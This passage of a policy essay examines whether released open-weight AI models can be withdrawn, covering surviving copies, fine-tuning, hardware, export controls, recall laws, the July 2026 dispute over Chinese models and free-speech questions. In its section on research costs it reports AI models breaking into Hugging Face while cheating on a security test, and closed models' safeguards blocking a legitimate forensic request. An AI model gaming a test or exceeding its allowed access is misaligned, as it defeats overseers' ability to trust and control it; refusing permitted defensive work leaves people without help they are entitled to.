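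Differences between holders make it more likely that a copy survives. If 9,900 people are certain to delete the model and 100 are certain to refuse, the average deletion rate is still 99 percent, but the chance that no copy survives is zero. A few holders who are merely reluctant to delete also have a large effect. Suppose all 9,900 copies in data centres disappear and 100 people have the rest. If each of the 100 deletes with probability 0.99, there is a 37 percent chance that the model is gone. If ten of them are collectors who are as likely to keep it as not, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,500.

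The figure of 2 in 10⁴⁴ should therefore not be taken literally for any real model. But the conclusion holds for any model that several hundred unconnected people have saved on their own drives, because no single decision or technical fault affects them all. A law could pressure all of them at once, and the next section covers how far such laws can reach.

### What a publishing halt would still achieve

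If open releases stopped, the strongest model that anyone can download would stay the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If open releases stopped with the gap at 8 points and closed models kept improving at that rate, the gap would grow to 22 points after one year and 36 after two.

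The gap might well grow faster. At 14 points a year, four months of progress would be only about 5 points rather than 8, so closed models were probably improving faster than their long-term trend in early 2026.

A wider gap would help defenders who have access to the better closed models, for example by letting them find and fix security flaws first, but it would not reduce what the old open models can do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models in cybersecurity. It also reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. If developers stopped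 publishing tomorrow, everyone with the GLM-5.3 files would still have a model that can do this.

The delay would also affect people unequally. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get something similar. A state agency or a criminal group might steal weights or train a model on a closed model's answers, while a volunteer who maintains security software probably could not. In Commey's illustrative baseline, which uses assumed rates, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because casual misuse and permanent losses could outweigh the benefit to defenders.

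### Do old models fade away?

Surviving copies would matter less if people abandoned old models quickly, and they do seem to, at least for everyday use. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers, counting a paper only if its researchers had used the model to produce a result. Use of a typical model rose, peaked and declined. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years and those from 2023 after about a year and a half. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half the peak, fell by 23 percent with each later release year. At that rate, a model released three years after another would last less than half as long. Release year predicted lifespan better than whether the model was open.

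Ordinary users move on even faster. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance paper, examined 11.5 million cases in which an OpenRouter user tried an open model for the first time. The user was still active on that model in the twelfth week in only 4.8 percent of these cases, compared with 5.4 percent for closed models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that open models tend to lose share when their developers stop improving them, while good new ones can attract substantial use within weeks.

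These studies measure use and do not track whether copies are deleted. A more serious problem is that all the data come from a period when developers kept releasing new open models. Trišović thinks the decline probably reflects competition from newer models, though the data cannot confirm it. A halt would end competition from new open models. Closed models would still attract most users, but anyone who needs a model on their own machine would have nothing newer to switch to. That group includes hospitals with confidential records and people whose requests a closed service would refuse. The users who most worry supporters of a halt are therefore probably the least likely to stop using existing models.

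### Further training

A model's abilities can change after its release because other people can train it further. Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on large amounts of code and then having it practise realistic programming tasks. The table gives Cursor's scores for the model before and after this training.

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
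| CursorBench, tasks from Cursor's own engineers | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench, tasks on a computer's command line | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, fixing faults in public software | 65.1 | 73.7 |

On CursorBench, this took the model past Claude Opus 4.6, at 58.2, and close to GPT-5.4, at 63.9. The test is Cursor's own and resembles the tasks the model trained on, so it shows the gain at its most favourable. Cursor's test set-up may account for almost all of the improvement in the last row, since Kimi K2.5's published score on that test was already 73.0. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a second, stronger model that the company built from the same downloaded files, using 25 times as many artificial training tasks.

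Cursor had data centres in several regions, which few holders of a model can afford. Smaller efforts can also produce large gains by training a model on a better model's answers. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, at its release in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a Qwen model of the same size that it had trained on answers from its own, much larger R1. This version scored 62 percent and needed no more memory than the original. After a halt to releases, anyone able to collect enough answers from closed models could still use them to improve existing copies of open ones.

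AI agents can now do some of this work themselves. *PostTrainBench* gave agents ten hours on a single H100 GPU to improve a basic model not yet trained to act as an assistant. The best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own assistant versions. That is well short of professional work, though the agents tested, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest.

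A publishing halt could forbid people to upload improved versions of existing models, but it would not stop people from making and using such versions privately. Anyone assessing the models left in circulation should therefore allow for several years of further training, not just consider the models' scores on the day the halt begins.

### Cheaper hardware

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500 could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the practical delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular tests. On this evidence, abilities that now need a data centre reach home computers within about a year.

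A publishing halt would interrupt most of the improvement in what AI models can do on a laptop, because the gains come mainly from new small models rather than better hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best open models that the most expensive MacBook Pro could run at different dates. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the top score on one index of model ability rose from 10 to 47. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, and its memory speed rose by only about half. Someone with only the May 2024 models could have run them faster on the newer laptop, but the best of them would still have scored about 10 unless somebody had trained it further.

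Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested successive models and chips to separate the gains from better models and better hardware. From 2023 to 2025, the accuracy that a local computer delivered per watt rose 5.3-fold. Models contributed a factor of 3.1 and hardware a factor of 1.7. Hardware contributed a factor of 5.9 when measured by the energy needed for each answer, because newer chips also finish sooner. Someone who kept using the same model would benefit only from the hardware gains, but a roughly sixfold energy saving in two years is still substantial.

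Compression can also make existing models fit on smaller computers. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights, which would take up 568 GB at 16 bits each. A user called antirez compressed it to 80.8 GB, small enough for the 128 GB laptop, by storing most of the weights in about two bits and the most sensitive ones in eight. The same method would still leave Kimi K3 at about 800 GB, more than six times the laptop's memory.

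For now, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of the largest open models, because few others can run them. A halt on running models would be more practical for these than for small ones, because most of the machines it would have to cover are in data centres. It would become harder to enforce as memory gets cheaper, because more of the people who had stored the files could run them.

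## What laws and restrictions on use can reach

A law can order people to delete their copies of a model, or make the model harder to get, use or run, but it cannot delete the files directly. The table sorts laws and proposals by what they act on.

| The rule acts on | Example | Effect on copies people already have |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | China's draft export controls of October 2026 | None, because the draft exempts technology that is already public |
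| Recall by the developer | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Probably reaches only copies the developer still controls |
| Hosting | US executive order under discussion in July 2026 | Would remove files from US hosts but not from users' disks |
| Use by organisations | US defence law of December 2025 | Removes DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems |
| Possession | UK clause on AI tools for making child abuse images | Makes keeping such a tool a crime |
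| Hardware | US limits on exports of AI chips | Leaves the files alone but limits who can run the largest models |

### Export controls and publication

A June 2026 order based on export law led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department required a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. US rules have long treated giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. They less clearly cover a hosted model, because its customers never receive the weights.

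Export controls mostly do not cover published weights. The US Export Administration Regulations exclude published technology and software, and posting a file on a website open to everyone counts as publishing. In January 2025 the Biden administration added some model weights to the list of controlled items, but the rule excluded models whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

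China's draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, proposed on 16 October 2026, have a similar gap. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website, app or API. It also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

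If Beijing adopts the draft, developers may need a licence to publish future Qwen or Kimi models abroad, but copies of the older models will stay on people's disks. The licence requirement could still give China some leverage. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that countries adopting Chinese models come to depend more on the next release than on the weights they already have.

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The last chokepoint for the weights themselves is just before a developer uploads them. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests at that stage for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed.

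### Duties to recall or shut down

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, letting the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, its removal from service or its disabling, but it has no separate definition for models. If recall means the same for models, a developer that deletes its page, asks other hosts to do the same and tells users to stop has probably carried out a recall, even if many copies remain. A recall request is addressed to the provider, so it places no duty on someone who has the file at home.

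California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The first version of the bill applied this to all copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody or control, which alarmed people who publish open models. The final version covered only training and any models or derivatives "controlled by a developer", so a company that had published its weights could have complied by switching off its own servers.

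### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. Within days, newspapers reported that the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese models. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists the measures as trade block-lists, security warnings and a possible executive order. Sharma adds that the order would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

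*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes what looked like a coordinated signal from officials. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of large-scale "distillation" of US models, which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Moonshot published K3's weights on the 27th anyway, so any later restriction comes too late to keep the model off private disks.

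The Entity List names foreign organisations that US companies need a licence to supply. Listing a lab does not appear to stop US companies from using its publicly released models, because someone who downloads a public file supplies nothing to the company that made it. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025, yet in July 2026 Hugging Face, a US company, openly ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a break-in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) suggests instead that listing a Chinese lab would effectively have banned US companies from using its models without a licence.

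Sanctions have a similar weakness, because they work mainly by blocking payments and contracts. Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress that they used Chinese models without any commercial agreement with the developers or payment to them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sanctions would affect large hosting businesses more, since K3's licence requires them to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot.

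Making hosts liable would reach furthest. Hugging Face is based in New York and would presumably take down the Chinese models, along with the derivatives that other users have posted. American cloud companies would stop offering the models to customers. But ModelScope in China would still have the files, and so would everyone who had downloaded them.

On 24 July, 25 companies published NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and because relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

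None of the original signatories of the open-weights letter sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Nvidia, one of those signatories, sells chips to people who run open models. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) records 235 signatories by 2 August.

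Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, and it could keep their weights secret. He also fears misuse, which a ban on use by US businesses would do nothing to prevent, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Anthropic asked for mandatory testing, tighter chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

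Mandatory testing could amount to a ban on the best open models, though Masnick (2026) overstates the case in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* by accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. A developer can still sell a closed model that fails a test by adding filters. Users can easily remove an open model's safeguards, so a regulator might reasonably judge it by what it can do without them. Anthropic calls open models a public good only if they lack dangerous capabilities. A few months later, some open models already failed that condition. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites a US developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

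### Months or years to remove a model

The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, began their investigation in April with letters to companies and published their joint report on 20 November 2026. They also examined whether US policy forces companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the accompanying announcement, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

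The news article *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's warning as being that removal would take several years and cost billions of dollars. The report's foreword, however, uses those terms for foreign technology such as Huawei's telecoms equipment, and puts the replacement of AI models at "months of work".

The evidence from companies fits the shorter estimate. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system would take six months. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. Replacing them would take testing and retraining, but nobody would have to remove physical equipment. By contrast, removing Chinese equipment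 from rural phone networks has required $4.98 billion from Congress, and Sharma reports that the work is unfinished after six years.

The foreword's greater concern is models that nobody knows are there. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that other companies buy. The report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a list would depend on records of where each model came from, but most model listings on Hugging Face don't identify a parent model, so a firm could comply in good faith and still be running Qwen under another name.

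In the annual defence bill of December 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. This rule reaches existing copies because the government controls its own computers. Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, and suggests that a true ban on downloads may not be lawful.

The report also calls for an American open-weight programme. Companies might drop more Chinese models because of such a programme than because of a ban, since a firm that switches to a better free model has little reason to keep the old one.

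### Making possession a crime

No country seems to have made it an offence to possess a general-purpose AI model. The closest case is a clause in the UK's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The clause makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool for generating images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison.

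The clause applies to things "made or adapted" for that purpose. It is therefore an offence to keep an adapter trained to produce such images, but not to keep an ordinary image generator that other people have used to make them. The law can be this strict because a tool made for that purpose has no legitimate use for a private person, whereas general models such as Qwen and Llama do.

A possession offence is the only measure in the table that applies directly to private copies. It raises the deletion rate δ in the earlier equations and makes people less willing to share, but the size of these effects is unknown. The police cannot see what is on an offline drive, so they would find most of the copies they did find while searching a computer for some other reason. Images of child abuse have been illegal to possess in Britain for decades and still circulate, though surely less openly than they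 otherwise would.

In January 2025, US Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban the import of AI technology developed in China. Critics read it as covering downloads of the weights of DeepSeek's general-purpose models. The bill has not become law, and because it targets imports, it would not on its face apply to copies people already had.

### Chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Anthropic wants those limits tightened. They are mainly meant to prevent the training of stronger models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips, so the controls would also mean fewer dangerous open models later.

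Chip controls limit how many instances of a released model can run, but not how many copies are stored, and they affect only models too large for ordinary computers. Chips that buyers already own keep working. China is also reducing its dependence on American hardware. Sharma reports that when DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their own products the same day.

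### What a ban on companies could achieve

A ban on hosting and business use could sharply cut the use of a model even if almost every copy of its files survived. Companies tend to obey because they have auditors, contracts and something to lose. DoorDash was able to tell investigators how many model families it had deployed, so it could presumably find and remove most of them if ordered to. Many people who use open models have no copy of their own and use them through a commercial host, which a regulator can identify.

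Suppose that companies account for 90 percent of a model's use and private users for the other 10, and that a ban stops 95 percent of the company use but none of the private use. Total use falls to 14.5 percent of its former level. The ban would be a success if its aim were to reduce American business's dependence on Chinese developers, or to limit how far those developers' choices shape the way banks and delivery firms treat their customers. For either aim, the copies left on hobbyists' drives would hardly matter.

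The same ban would do little to reduce criminal use. If criminals account for 1 percent of the original use and ignore the ban, they will use the models as much as before, and their share of the remaining use will rise to about 7 percent. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House report, citing public accounts, says the attacker used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. A rule about what American companies may run would not have applied to that attack.

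Limits on hosting would inconvenience some attackers, because those who want the largest models but have no GPUs must rent access. Hosts in other countries could still sell it to them. A ban adopted by the United States alone would therefore work best against law-abiding Americans, which suits the goal of ending dependence but not that of preventing misuse.

### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict what people publish and read. Lawyers disagree about whether it protects model weights. They argue over the precedent set in a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program and a paper about it. He sued, and a district court held that the source code was speech and that the export restriction was an unconstitutional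 "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before publishing.

A Lawfare essay recounting the case argues that it creates no general right to distribute weights. People write and read source code, but weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can read them as an argument or a set of instructions. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expression and deserve the strongest constitutional protection, though it accepts that governments may regulate AI systems. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) relies on the right to receive information from any source, which would help an American who wants to download a Chinese model.

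*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes a middle position. It says the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet it still classifies limits on open release as a prior restraint. Critics of SB 1047 complained that the bill made weights harder to distribute. A third article in Lawfare called their constitutional argument "quite weak", though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the constitutional question as open but still advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

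These doubts are specific to the United States. They apply most strongly to requiring a licence to publish or banning downloads, and very little to restricting what the Pentagon may install, which may be why Congress has kept to rules of that last kind.

### Costs to research and competition

An unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. When Hugging Face asked closed models to analyse the attack, their safeguards blocked the request because the evidence consisted of real attack commands. So it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines, which kept its data in-house. It worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Under a ban on Chinese models, Hugging Face would have needed an American open model that was good enough for the job.

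Scientists have similar needs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers who had kept copies could continue using them, but a student starting a year later would have to find a copy.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares bans to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims and carry serious costs. One can oppose a ban and still support some rules for open models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open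 Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks before release.

### Permanence as a benefit

Many users want an open model because nobody can take it back. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only AI that users can truly own. People can use a closed model only as long as the company allows, and on its terms. The essay suggests that if people come to depend on AI for most of their work, owning it could decide whether they live as independent farmers or as "corporate serfs".

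In June, Anthropic's customers saw how quickly a government can remove a closed model. A developer can also raise its prices, block a subject or go out of business. People who have downloaded a model and can run it on their own computers avoid these risks. Dissidents can also use it to avoid governments that want to monitor who asks what.

Countries also have an interest in models that a supplier cannot cut off. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI", DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma writes that Southeast Asia's leading regional models draw on both American and Chinese open models, so no single supplier can cut the region off. A law strong enough to recall every copy would also give some government the power to cut off other countries. A country that owns the file is still only partly independent, because it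 may need someone else's chips, cloud service and next model.

Astral Codex Ten expects open models to cause some harm and favors restricting them only after they do. It argues that the public rarely supports precautions but reacts quickly to a disaster, and that early attacks will probably be small because AI will make a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective. But a ban adopted after the first attack would stop later releases and leave the attacker's model in circulation, along with any better models developers had published before the ban.

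The danger from surviving copies depends on how fast defences can catch up. A company can patch a software flaw in days, so a model that finds such flaws becomes less dangerous as the patches spread. Amodei worries that biology is different, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If a government waits for the first such attack before restricting the model, thousands of people may already have copies.
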